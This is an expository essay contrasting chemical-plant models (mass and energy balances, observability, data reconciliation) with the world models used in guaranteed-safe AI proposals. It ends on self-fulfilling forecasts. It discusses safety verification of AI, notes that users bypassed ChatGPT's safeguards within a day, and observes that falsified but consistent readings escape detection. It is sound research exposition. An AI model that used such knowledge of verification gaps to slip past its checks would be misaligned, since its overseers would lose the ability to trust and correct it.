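# Why physical plants are easier to model than the open-ended environments of advanced AI

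## Plant models and the world models proposed for safe AI

A plant model is a set of equations, or a piece of software, that predicts how an industrial process responds to its operators' actions. In control engineering, a "plant" is any physical process under control, such as a reactor, a refinery unit or a water works. Engineers test a new controller against a plant model before they let it move real valves. Some AI researchers want to check advanced AI in a comparable way. They would describe the AI's surroundings mathematically, specify which outcomes are acceptable, and then prove that the AI will keep to them, or at least bound the chance that it won't. These proposals are called guaranteed-safe AI. They need a model of whatever the AI can affect, which extends well beyond industrial equipment if the AI advises people, writes software or manages money.

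A test at a Japanese chemical plant illustrates the engineering practice. The plant belongs to the materials company JSR and has a distillation column that separates two substances with similar boiling points. Operators set the valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not handle the sudden changes in air temperature caused by rain and snow. Yokogawa, the control-systems manufacturer that ran the test with JSR, replaced the manual work with a controller that used reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error (Yokogawa, 2022). The controller learned in a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design information. They then checked it against past operating data, including its behaviour when problems occurred, and against live data, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them. Finally they connected it to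 the column, leaving the safety interlocks in place. It ran for 35 days in January and February 2022, and the product met its specifications. This is the company's own account and covers one column in one winter. The company has since repeated the sequence on a larger scale. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated AI agents, which also learned in a simulator first, now control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

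### States, inputs and predictive control

The state of a plant is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how the model evolves. Before the JSR test, Yokogawa tried its algorithm on a training rig in which water runs through three tanks and the controller has to hold the level in the lowest one. The state of this rig is the three water levels. An input is something the controller sets, such as a valve opening. A disturbance is an influence the controller does not set, such as the random changes in flow that devices on the rig produce. Measurements are instrument readings, which may be noisy and cover only part of the state.

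In symbols, engineers usually write

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)) and y(k) = c(x(k), u(k), d(k)),

where x is the state, u the input, d the disturbance, y the measurement and k the number of the time step. A plant model supplies approximations of f and c. The gap between its predictions and what the plant does is the model-plant mismatch. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) adds one more argument to both functions, to stand for slow changes in the equipment itself. As that quantity drifts, a controller that once worked well can degrade until it no longer controls the process acceptably.

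The most relevant use of such models here is model predictive control (MPC), which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) traces to the process industries, particularly chemical engineering, in the 1970s. At each time step, the controller uses the model to search for the sequence of inputs that gives the lowest total cost over the next N steps, within the limits on states and inputs. It applies only the first input, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again, one step further on. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes this cycle as plan, act, measure and replan. Because the controller keeps remeasuring, a model that is roughly right about the next few minutes can be good enough, even if it would be badly wrong about tomorrow.

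The controller also needs to know the present state, which the instruments may not show directly. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) describes an estimator that finds the state and disturbance that best explain recent data, by minimising the squared distance between the model's outputs and the plant's measurements. The controller then plans ahead, assuming that the plant will evolve as the model predicts and that the disturbances will stay constant over the planning period. Neither assumption is exactly true of a sewage works, but the next round of measurements limits the resulting errors.

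A digital twin is a plant model that engineers keep up to date with data from the real plant and use to make decisions. The term emerged at NASA around 2010. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) treats a two-way flow of information as essential. Data from the physical system correct the model, and the model's predictions lead to changes in the physical system. The report's definition also covers natural and social systems, and its examples include cities, patients and hospital operations as well as nuclear reactors, so the term doesn't indicate how predictable the original system is.

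### The definition of guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals and gave its standard definition. A guaranteed-safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that shows, by a proof or a bound on probability, that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

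The formal definition of a world model resembles a plant model in control engineering. Like f, a world model takes a state and an action as input. The main difference is that a simple plant model returns a single next state, whereas a world model returns a set of probability distributions over next states and observations, so it can represent both chance and ignorance of the odds. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of an AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) with a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

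Under this definition, the world model should also cover every potential future effect of the AI and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of including too much. It need not be a complete model of the world, since Dalrymple and colleagues let the level of detail depend on the specification and on where the AI will work. A controller that sets the valves on one column has few relevant effects. Their example at the other extreme is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who takes it and what happens afterwards, so a robust formal version of the rule would need a very detailed world model.

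### Levels 0 to 5

The same paper ranks ways of making world models by how much safety each would give if it succeeded.

- Level 0 has no world model. Assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data and the design of the AI. A chatbot whose developer relies on testing alone belongs here. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release.
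- Level 1 uses a trained simulator as a black box. Systems that learn from video to predict how a scene will unfold are a current example. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, credits learned models of this general kind with strong prediction, but observes that operating assumptions, causal dependencies and safety constraints often remain outside the model.
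- Level 2 uses machine learning to generate probabilistic causal models, which state what influences what and how strongly. Developers test the generator by asking whether it gives enough credence to models that people have already made. Given data on an epidemic, for instance, it ought to put some weight on the models in the epidemiological literature.
- Level 3 uses probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full. A language model might write a program that describes traffic at a junction, and traffic engineers would then go through all of it.
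- Level 4 uses models that come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law, meaning roughly that the simplification leaves out nothing the physics allows. One would be a model of a fluid with a proof linking it to a model of the molecules, and so on down. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes such abstractions in its research agenda and calls them "challenging to construct".
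- Level 5 does without a world model and proves the specification for all possible worlds. A proof that a program sorts every list correctly has this form. It holds for the program as a mathematical object, and attackers have broken formally verified systems by interfering with the physical hardware underneath.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and simultaneously build a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can use. The proposal is a research vision, but it draws on separate results for several of its parts.

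Plant models don't fit the scale neatly. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand to reach Level 4 or 5, but an ordinary plant simulator would not meet the wording of those levels and is closer to Level 3. Engineers write it from design data, tune it and compare it with the plant, and nobody derives it by formal proof from fundamental physics. Physics alone would not be enough for Level 4 either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a perfect physical theory does not tell anyone whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to be discovered.

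Dalrymple and colleagues say the hand-written approach has succeeded where the operating environment is "known or controllable", and cite controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars. For an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, they accept that a fully manual model may never be accurate enough. Machine learning would then have to supply all or part of the model. They also allow a single system to combine rigorous models of its sensors with weaker ones of its social surroundings. Researchers disagree about how far a deliberately cautious model of people can make up for an inaccurate one.

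The question has become more pressing as proofs have become easier to produce. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency dropped a planned phase of specialised machine-learning work because general frontier models were about to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, moves that phase's £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification, to be applied first to cybersecurity and later to physical systems. Ammann expects that as verification scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme's possible applications include industrial process control,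 wastewater operations, epidemiology and macroeconomics. For scientific models like those in the last two fields, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency, a considerably weaker standard than correctness.

### Five differences between plants and open environments

A steam locomotive is a complicated machine, but its safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches because it runs on rails and very rarely leaves them. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, uses this example to explain how engineers can make general statements about complex devices. Worden also argues that an AI's unforeseen consequences affect the human social world as much as the physical one, so a world model used as a guardrail must include people. Plants have several features that, like rails, limit the situations a model must cover. The table compares five of them with cases where they are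 weak or missing.

| Feature | In a plant | In an open environment |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation laws: what accumulates equals what enters minus what leaves, plus what is generated | The water level in a tank follows from the flows in and out | No balance limits how many people copy a piece of advice |
| Bounded states: the relevant quantities are few and stay within known limits | A tank is somewhere between empty and full | Users can bring a chatbot any request, including kinds that its designers never listed |
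| Stationarity: the rules generating the data stay the same while the model is in use | Equipment wears slowly enough for engineers to retune the model | Drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them |
| Observability: measurements over time reveal the state | An estimator works out conditions in a wastewater plant from its instruments | Nobody has an instrument for a user's intentions |
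| Absence of adversaries and strategic people | Rain disturbs a distillation column but does not react to the controller | Users search for ways around an AI's safeguards |

The example of the drivers comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, who use it to show how a million miles of safe driving could stop being good evidence. They add that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume from the outset that conditions will shift.

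All five differences are matters of degree. Operators controlled JSR's column manually for years because standard methods could not handle its disturbances. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a review, reports that complex manufacturing processes are hard to model accurately and that their states are hard to estimate. Plants also have staff, suppliers and sometimes intruders, and their models need upkeep. Open-ended environments, for their part, have some regularity, because people obey physical limits and keep to many habits. A designer can also narrow an AI's environment by restricting what the AI may do. How large each difference is, and how much it matters for a guarantee, are empirical as well as mathematical questions.

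### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical theory can establish what follows from a set of assumptions, for instance that a certain controller will keep a tank from overflowing if the inflow never exceeds a stated rate, but it cannot establish that a real inflow stays within that rate. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that only a closed system, such as a proof in logic, can be verified, in the sense of being shown to be true. A numerical model of nature always has imperfectly known parameters and hidden assumptions, two errors in it can cancel out, and several different models can fit the same data. Agreement with observation therefore confirms a model only partly, though more numerous and varied observations make it more credible. They thought the same was probably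 true of many economic and AI models. By their standard a chemical plant is an open system too, and the proofs of guaranteed-safe AI apply to the real world only as far as the world model matches it.

Engineers use a more modest standard. The National Academies report defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses, so a model can be good enough for one use and useless for another. Controlled experiments suit this standard well because an experimenter can change a single condition and measure how the prediction error changes, though the result may not hold outside the range tested. Operating records cover years of wear, faulty instruments and staff changes that no laboratory reproduces, but companies choose what to publish. Surveys of engineers reach more sites but depend on what respondents remember and are willing to report.

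Electricity grids and road traffic are useful test cases because they combine well-understood physics with people who pursue their own ends. If the physical part of a forecast is accurate and the human part is not, that is fairly direct evidence about what makes these systems hard to model, though researchers can seldom vary one part while holding the other fixed. Incident reports can prove that a system was open when its designers thought it was closed, and can often show how. Researchers can't calculate a failure rate from these reports unless they also know how many similar systems ran without trouble.

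## Why the mathematics of a plant is tractable

Chemical engineers often begin with a stirred tank, a vessel with liquid flowing in and out at the same rate and a stirrer that keeps the contents uniform. It is about the simplest useful plant, and a few lines of algebra can bound its behaviour for as long as it runs. The same algebra shows which facts an engineer still has to measure.

### The mass balance of a stirred tank

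Take a tank that holds V = 1 m³ of liquid, with a flow of q = 0.1 m³/min. The average stay in the tank, V/q, is then 10 minutes. The feed contains a reactant at a concentration of c_in = 2 kmol/m³ (a kilomole, or kmol, is a fixed number of molecules). Inside the tank the reactant turns into a product at a rate proportional to its own concentration, c. Chemists call this a first-order reaction, and the constant of proportionality, k, is its rate constant. (The letters c and k had other meanings in the general equations for a plant model.) The conservation law for the reactant is

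V dc/dt = q(c_in − c) − kVc.

The first term on the right is inflow minus outflow, and the second is what the reaction uses up. Substituting the numbers gives dc/dt = 0.2 − (0.1 + k)c.

Suppose we know only that k is not negative. At c = 0 the equation gives dc/dt = 0.2, so the concentration rises. At c = 2 it gives dc/dt = −2k, so the concentration falls or does not change. A concentration that starts between 0 and 2 therefore stays in that range. The range is an invariant set, meaning a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside. This holds for any non-negative k, even one that changes with temperature or over time. It also holds if the flow varies, as long as the flow never reverses.

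A rough measurement of k gives a tighter set. In a steady state dc/dt = 0, so c = 0.2/(0.1 + k), which is 1.33 kmol/m³ if k is 0.05 per minute and 0.8 if k is 0.15. However k varies between those two values, the interval from 0.8 to 1.33 is invariant, by the same check at its two ends. A concentration that starts outside the interval moves at least 95% of the way to it within 20 minutes. A threefold uncertainty in k thus produces a modest uncertainty in the concentration, which does not grow over time because the flow keeps replacing the tank's contents. Letting k take any value in a range, with no probabilities attached, is an example of nondeterminism, one of the ways a world model can represent ignorance.

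### The reaction invariant and the temperature ceiling

Now let the reaction give off 50,000 kJ of heat for each kilomole that reacts. The liquid has a density of 1,000 kg/m³ and a heat capacity of 4.2 kJ/kg K, the feed arrives at 300 K (27 °C), and the tank is adiabatic, meaning that no heat passes through its walls. The energy balance is

dT/dt = (q/V)(300 − T) + βkc, with β = 50,000/(1,000 × 4.2) ≈ 11.9.

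Here β is the number of degrees by which the liquid warms when 1 kmol/m³ of reactant is used up. The reaction appears in both balances, as −kc in the one for concentration and as +βkc in the one for temperature. Multiplying the first by β and adding the two makes the reaction terms cancel. If z = T + βc, then

dz/dt = (q/V)(z_in − z), with z_in = 300 + 11.9 × 2 ≈ 323.8 K.

Chemical engineers call z a reaction invariant because only the flow can change it. Its value at time t, in minutes, is z_in + (z(0) − z_in)e^(−t/10). If z starts at or below 323.8 K, it never goes higher. Since c is never negative, T = z − βc never exceeds z, so the temperature cannot exceed about 323.8 K (51 °C) however fast the reaction runs. With k = 0.1, for example, the tank settles at c = 1 and T = 311.9 K.

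Which ceiling holds depends on the starting condition. If an operator fills the tank with feed preheated to 340 K, z starts at 363.8 K, which is 40 K too high. The excess falls to 15 K after 10 minutes and 2 K after 30, and in the meantime only the higher ceiling holds.

This is close to an ideal case for guaranteed-safe AI. The two balances can serve as the world model, and the specification can be that the tank never gets hotter than 330 K. A verifier could then approve any controller that acts only through the feed valve, even a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof does not depend on how the controller chooses its actions.

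The temperature ceiling depends on the assumptions that there is one known reaction, that the stirrer mixes perfectly, and that no heat comes from outside. The density, heat capacity and heat of reaction must also be constant, as must the temperature and concentration of the feed. Some of these assumptions are easy to defend. For instance, the stirrer does work on the liquid, but Nob Hill Publishing's *The Energy Balance for Chemical Reactors* (2025), a set of textbook slides, neglects this unless the mixture is very viscous. The assumption of one known reaction is harder to defend. Hazard reviewers calculate a similar ceiling for vessels that lose their cooling, and they have to check whether that temperature would set off a second reaction that heats the vessel further, as Prach and Zhao explain in *Review on hazard classification methodology*.

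The same cancellation occurs in other reacting systems. *Explicit Integration of Extremely-Stiff Reaction Networks* (2011) derives such conservation laws from the list of reactions alone, without reaction rates. In a closed vessel with S chemical species and R independent reactions, S − R combinations of the amounts stay constant. Because these combinations are fixed and amounts can't be negative, the mixture stays within a region that *A Multi-Time-Scale Analysis of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2015) calls the reaction simplex. If one substance turns into another, the region is a line segment, because their concentrations always add up to the same total.

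Fjeld, Asbjørnsen and Åström (1974), in *Reaction Invariants and Their Importance in the Analysis of Eigenvectors*, extended the idea to the continuous stirred tank. Srinivasan, Amrhein and Bonvin, in *Reaction and Flow Invariants in Chemical Reaction Systems*, later separated the effects of reactions from those of flows for any number of species and feeds. Their example is a reaction of ethanol with phthalyl chloride, with seven species, three reactions and two feeds. Their full model has eight differential equations, but five are enough once the invariants are eliminated. They also show that the energy balance gives one more invariant if no heat comes from outside, which is the z of the simple tank.

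Blokhuis, Lacoste and Gaspard (2018), in *Reaction kinetics in open reactors and serial transfers between closed reactors*, write that all conservation laws are broken in a flow reactor. They mean that quantities which are constant in a closed vessel are no longer constant when liquid flows through. Each one moves exponentially towards its value in the feed, by the same equation as z. Some reaction networks in such tanks oscillate or behave chaotically, but these quantities still follow smooth curves, so an engineer can predict certain sums of concentrations exactly even when the individual concentrations are unpredictable in detail.

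### What the balances leave open

A ceiling on the temperature is much weaker than a forecast of it. Nob Hill Publishing gives an example with the same feed concentration and nearly the same liquid, but with a reaction that releases six times as much heat. The feed is at 298 K, and the ceiling is 448 K. The reaction speeds up steeply as it warms, so the heat it releases makes it release heat faster. With an average stay of 15 minutes, the tank has a cold steady state with little reaction, a hot one with nearly complete reaction, and an unstable one between them. If an operator reduces the flow until the average stay is 30.9 minutes, the tank sits at 311 K with 9% of the reactant converted. If the operator reduces the flow slightly more, the tank ignites and ends near 448 K. The ceiling is correct throughout, but it would not help an operator whose vessel was only safe up to 350 K.

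To predict which state the tank will reach, the engineer needs experiments that show how the rate constant varies with temperature. With different constants and a cooling system, the same equations have no stable steady state when fluid stays in the tank for an average of 35 minutes, so the temperature oscillates indefinitely, with swings of more than 80 K.

When the tank is cooled, conservation of energy requires the heat that leaves it to enter the coolant, but the rate of transfer depends on another measured quantity, a coefficient that varies with the flow, the wall and any deposits on the wall. A jacket colder than the tank can only lower z, so the ceiling still holds, but a heating jacket can push the tank above it.

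Turbulence is harder to model. Blokhuis and colleagues start from a balance at every point in the liquid and reach the simple tank equation by assuming that stirring makes the concentrations uniform. If stirring doesn't do this, as may happen in a large vessel, the engineer needs the velocity of the liquid everywhere. The laws of fluid motion are known, but calculating every eddy in an industrial vessel usually takes far too much computation, so engineers use approximations fitted to experiments.

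Equipment sets bounds where the chemistry does not. A valve can only move between shut and fully open, a pump has a maximum flow, and a tank has a fixed capacity. These limits restrict both how far and how fast the state can change. If the pump in the example can deliver at most 0.2 m³/min and k is at most 0.15, then c can rise by no more than 0.4 kmol/m³ per minute and fall by no more than 0.3. It therefore needs at least five minutes to cross its whole range, so an instrument that takes a reading every minute will detect the change while it is still under way.

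These limits have a drawback, because a valve that is fully open cannot open further. *A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design* (Territo, Briceno-Mena and Romagnoli, 2026) simulates a plant with 134 state variables, in which an unstable stirred tank feeds a distillation column and unused reactant returns to the tank. One design recovered a lot of heat but left the cooling valve little room to move. When production rose by 10%, the valve spent 75% of the run at one limit or the other, and the reactor temperature swung between 356 and 372 K about every 23 minutes. The valve limits largely determined the size of the swings.

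The same simulations show that a common shortcut can mislead. Engineers often judge stability from a linear approximation of the plant near its normal operating point, which gives an index of how quickly oscillations die away. Of 2,016 simulated runs, 82 ended in lasting oscillation. A threshold on the index that avoided most false alarms missed many of these, and one that caught 60 of them also flagged 173 runs that did not oscillate. A classifier that used the first 100 minutes after each upset also caught 60, with 5 false alarms. Although the researchers had written every equation in this plant, running the simulation was still the most reliable way to find out what it would do.

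### Working out the state from the instruments

A bound on the state is useful for a proof, but a controller also needs the present state. For a linear model there is an exact test of observability, that is, of whether measurements over time reveal the state. It goes back to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman. Write the model as dx/dt = Ax and the measurements as y = Hx, where x is a list of n state variables, measured as deviations from a steady state, and A and H are matrices. Then stack up the rows of

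H, HA, HA², …, HA^(n−1).

The system is observable if and only if this stack has rank n, meaning it contains n independent rows. The first block corresponds to the readings, the second to their rate of change, the third to the rate of change of that rate, and so on. Each independent row gives one more equation for the unknown state.

In the stirred tank the state is (c, T). With k held constant, the two rows of A are (−(0.1 + k), 0) and (βk, −0.1). If the only instrument is a thermometer, then H = (0, 1) and HA = (βk, −0.1). These rows are independent as long as βk is not zero, so a thermometer is enough to find the concentration when the reaction is running and gives off heat. The reactant warms the liquid at a rate of βkc, and the engineer can solve the energy balance for c. If k = 0.1 and the temperature is steady at 311.9 K, the reaction must be adding 1.19 K per minute to make up for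 the cold feed, so c is 1.

The reverse arrangement, with only a concentration meter, fails the test. Here H = (1, 0) and HA = (−(0.1 + k), 0), so one row is a multiple of the other and the rank is 1. The temperature can't be determined from the readings because, with a constant k, it doesn't affect the concentration. In a real reactor k usually depends on temperature, and then the test generally succeeds.

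The thermometer method requires a value for k, but with the reaction invariant the engineer can find the concentration without knowing how fast the reaction runs. After half an hour of flow, 95% of any initial error in z has gone, so z is close to 323.8 K whatever the tank held at first, and c = (323.8 − T)/11.9. Srinivasan and colleagues prove more generally that if meters measure at least as many suitable species as there are independent reactions, the invariants give the concentrations of the rest. In their seven-species example three meters suffice, and errors in the assumed starting mixture shrink as fresh feed dilutes it.

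The rank test gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't measure how much instrument noise affects the estimate. In the tank, an error of 0.1 K in the temperature causes an error of less than 0.01 kmol/m³ in the estimated concentration. If the reaction gave off a hundredth as much heat, the rank would still be 2, but the same 0.1 K would cause an error of 0.84 kmol/m³, making the estimate nearly worthless.

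Even a densely instrumented plant leaves some quantities unmeasured. A modern distillation column may have twenty or thirty trays, and measuring composition on every one is too expensive, according to *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (Patra, Tripathy and colleagues, 2026). Operators typically have a few temperature and pressure readings and must infer the rest. Patra and colleagues trained a neural network to do this, penalising it during training whenever its predictions broke the mass and energy balances. On data from a simulated column, its error was 44.6% lower than that of the best network trained on data alone. This is a small test, but it illustrates how the balances can compensate for missing instruments.

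Even in a very simple plant whose physics is thoroughly understood, sensor readings may not be enough to determine every quantity. *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (Imhogiemhe, Jus and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of a closed water loop with one pump, four pressure readings and one flow reading. The researchers wanted to identify which of six internal parameters had changed. In simulation, the two parameters that describe the pump affected all five readings in the same way except at certain valve positions, so the researchers had to treat them as one. With that allowance, their method located 95% of the simulated faults.

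### Redundant meters and faulty ones

Conservation laws also let engineers check the instruments. Suppose that one pipe splits into two and the flow is steady. The meters read 101 units in, and 60 and 38 out. The outflows add up to 98, so at least one reading is wrong. Data reconciliation is the method of finding the smallest set of corrections that makes the balance hold. Formally, it minimises

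Σ (corrected value − reading)²/σ²,

subject to the balance, where σ² is the variance of each meter's error. If the variances are equal, the three missing units divide equally among the meters, and the corrected flows are 100, 61 and 39. If the inflow meter had four times the variance of the others, it would take most of the correction, and the result would be 99, 60.5 and 38.5.

An imbalance of 3 can occur even when no meter is faulty. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the imbalance has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7, and chance alone would produce an imbalance of 3 or more about one time in twelve. But if the inflow meter drifts until it reads 110, the imbalance is 12, about seven standard deviations, which is too large to credibly attribute to chance. Reconciling the data anyway would give 106, 64 and 42, which spreads the error to the readings of two meters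 that were working properly.

This single balance proves that something is wrong but doesn't identify the faulty meter. An outflow meter that reads 12 too low would have produced the same gap. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, show that when the only constraint is one total balance, the standard test gives every meter exactly the same score. If a second meter on the inflow pipe reads 100, an engineer can find the faulty meter by leaving out each of the four in turn and checking whether the rest balance. The remaining readings agree to within 2 units when the meter that reads 110 is left out, but a gap of 10 or more remains when any other meter is left out.

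A measurement is redundant if the engineer could calculate it from the others. Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* treats redundancy as a counterpart of observability, since removing a redundant meter leaves the state just as observable. The guide also reports an early simulation of a 61-stream network in which reconciliation reduced the total error by 42 to 60%, depending on how many streams had meters.

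The extra information can come from chemistry instead of another meter. In one of Tamhane and Mah's examples, two streams enter a unit and two leave. When only the total flow is balanced, all four meters score 0.625, which doesn't suggest an error. But the streams contain three components in known proportions, and each component has to balance separately. Using those three balances, the scores are 1.08, 2.73, 2.62 and 0.13. The threshold is 2.49, so the second and third meters are suspect. Testing each balance by itself had detected nothing, because the two meters' errors roughly cancelled in each one.

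When the balances make two readings equally suspect, physical limits can show which is more likely to be wrong. Tamhane and Mah also analyse a plant that makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, where two hydrogen readings receive identical scores. Recalculating the flows without the first reading gives sensible values everywhere, but recalculating them without the second gives negative hydrogen flows in five streams, which is impossible in that plant. The first reading is therefore more likely to be wrong.

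The method also works outside simulations, with the help of additional rules. Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad (2023), in *Flow Fusion*, applied it to an oil field off Norway where every well has three sources of oil flow data: a physical meter, a physics-based calculation from pressures and temperatures, and a machine-learning model. For parts of eleven days in spring 2021, the physics-based calculation returned zero for a well that was open and producing. The statistical test flagged all three sources because the false zeros had pulled the reconciled value away from the good readings. To identify the failed source, the engineers needed an additional rule, such as distrusting a very low reading from a well that should be flowing. The company that sells the system wrote the paper and chose the example, but the limitation it reports is the one the theory predicts.

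All of these tests check for inconsistency, on the assumption that errors are accidental. If someone falsified several readings so that they still balanced, the tests would not detect it.

### Fast dynamics and slow ageing

No plant keeps the same rules for ever. Deposits build up on heat exchangers, which engineers call fouling, and catalysts lose their activity. The mathematics stays manageable because these changes are usually much slower than the ones that the controller deals with. In symbols,

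dx/dt = f(x, u, θ) and dθ/dt = εg(x, u, θ),

where x and u are the state and the inputs, as before, θ stands for the slowly changing properties of the equipment, and ε is a small number. Over a few hours θ hardly moves, and the engineer can treat it as constant.

Suppose the tank's reaction depends on a catalyst, and ageing steadily reduces k from 0.15 to 0.05 per minute over 180 days. The steady concentration climbs from 0.8 to 1.33 kmol/m³, so a model that was never updated would end up badly wrong. But the tank responds within minutes, and 180 days is about 26,000 times the average time material spends in it. At any moment the actual concentration lags behind the steady value for the current k by less than 0.00003 kmol/m³. The steady value moves by at most 0.005 kmol/m³ in a day and 0.035 in a week. A weekly laboratory sample is therefore enough to keep k up to date, and the controller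 can use a fixed value between samples. The temperature ceiling does not depend on k, so it needs no updating.

This works because the two time scales are far enough apart that engineers can collect many measurements before the rules change much. Greg Stanley and Associates describe a method that Stanley and Mah developed to exploit this gap in what they called quasi-steady-state systems. It combines the balances with a running statistical estimate of sensor biases and of slow quantities such as heat-transfer coefficients. Exxon used related methods to control a working chemical plant. Engineers can learn how quickly models decay in practice only from operating records.

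The gap is not always there. In the plant that Territo and colleagues simulated, the feed contains a little of a light substance that does not react. It recirculates with the unused reactant and leaves only through a small purge stream. When its share of the feed rose by half, the plant was still drifting at the end of a 25-hour run. This accounts for nearly all of the 17.5% of runs that had neither settled nor fallen into a lasting oscillation. The individual units in such a plant may respond in minutes, but the recycle loop makes the plant as a whole respond much more slowly. An engineer who tested the model for an afternoon could miss the drift or mistake it for ageing.

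Ageing is also not always visible. *A survey of models of degradation for control applications* (Zagorowska, Wu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes wear that alters the relation between a plant's inputs and outputs from wear that does not. Fouling in a heat exchanger alters this relation. The outlet temperature gradually departs from its expected value, and the engineer can correct the model. A growing crack in the same heat exchanger leaves every routine reading unchanged until the exchanger leaks, and finding it earlier takes specialist equipment that is not normally part of the control system.

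## Why environments that contain people and other agents are harder to predict

A forecast of a stirred tank's temperature affects the tank only if an operator moves a valve in response, and the model's equations already include the valve. People who read a forecast about themselves, however, may change their plans in ways that no equation in the model covers. An environment is reflexive if it behaves differently because someone has predicted it or acted on the prediction.

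In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern held that any authoritative economic forecast would cause economic activity of its own and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument and gives everyday examples of predictions that affect outcomes. If a traffic service forecasts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

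### When a public forecast can come true

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered Morgenstern with a short proof. Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election forecasts the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which nobody else sees, from public ones, which can change the outcome. Let p be a published forecast of some share between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the share that results once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p.

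The difference R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because a share cannot fall below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because a share cannot exceed 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some value of p from 0 to 1. A forecast of that value, called a fixed point, comes true after publication.

The proof does not show where the fixed point is, but a forecaster can try to find it by publishing a forecast, observing the outcome, and publishing that outcome as the next forecast. Suppose an app forecasts the share of drivers who will use a certain bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when they expect a crowd. If a forecast of p leads to an actual share of R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, the fixed point is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. Starting from 0.8, the app's next forecasts are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525. Each error is half the size of the last, so the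 forecasts converge to the fixed point.

Now suppose that drivers react more strongly, so that R(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p. The fixed point is 0.5, so an app that forecast exactly 0.5 would be right. But an app that starts at 0.52 then forecasts 0.47, 0.545 and 0.4325, and each error is 1.5 times the previous one. A share cannot exceed 1, and the app reaches that limit by the ninth forecast. From then on it alternates between forecasting that everyone will use the bridge and that nobody will, and it is wrong every time.

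A more careful app could avoid this problem by publishing the midpoint between its last forecast and the last outcome, which would move its forecast from 0.52 to 0.495 and then to 0.501. It could also work out the drivers' reaction from its first two forecasts and their outcomes. When the forecast fell by 0.05, the outcome rose by 0.075, so the slope is −1.5 and the fixed point is 0.5. This assumes that the drivers' reaction stays the same between observations. If a road closure elsewhere had meanwhile added 0.03 to the bridge's share, the app would have estimated the slope as −2.1.

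Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that to be right straight away, a forecaster has to know R, which includes how far people will believe the forecast. In the first bridge example, if only half as many drivers responded, the slope would be −0.25 and the fixed point would move from 0.533 to 0.64. In Palacio-Vera's model, people are either "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, or "trackers", who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If there are enough hermits, and people revise their expectations after each error, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a forecast can come true simply because it was published.

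A fixed point is also less certain to exist in a whole economy than on one bridge. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public forecast, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas applied a related argument to government policy. Economists at the time fitted equations to past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the numbers in these equations partly reflect how people had learned to behave under the old policy. A new policy gives people reason to behave differently, which changes the numbers the government is using to predict the policy's effects.

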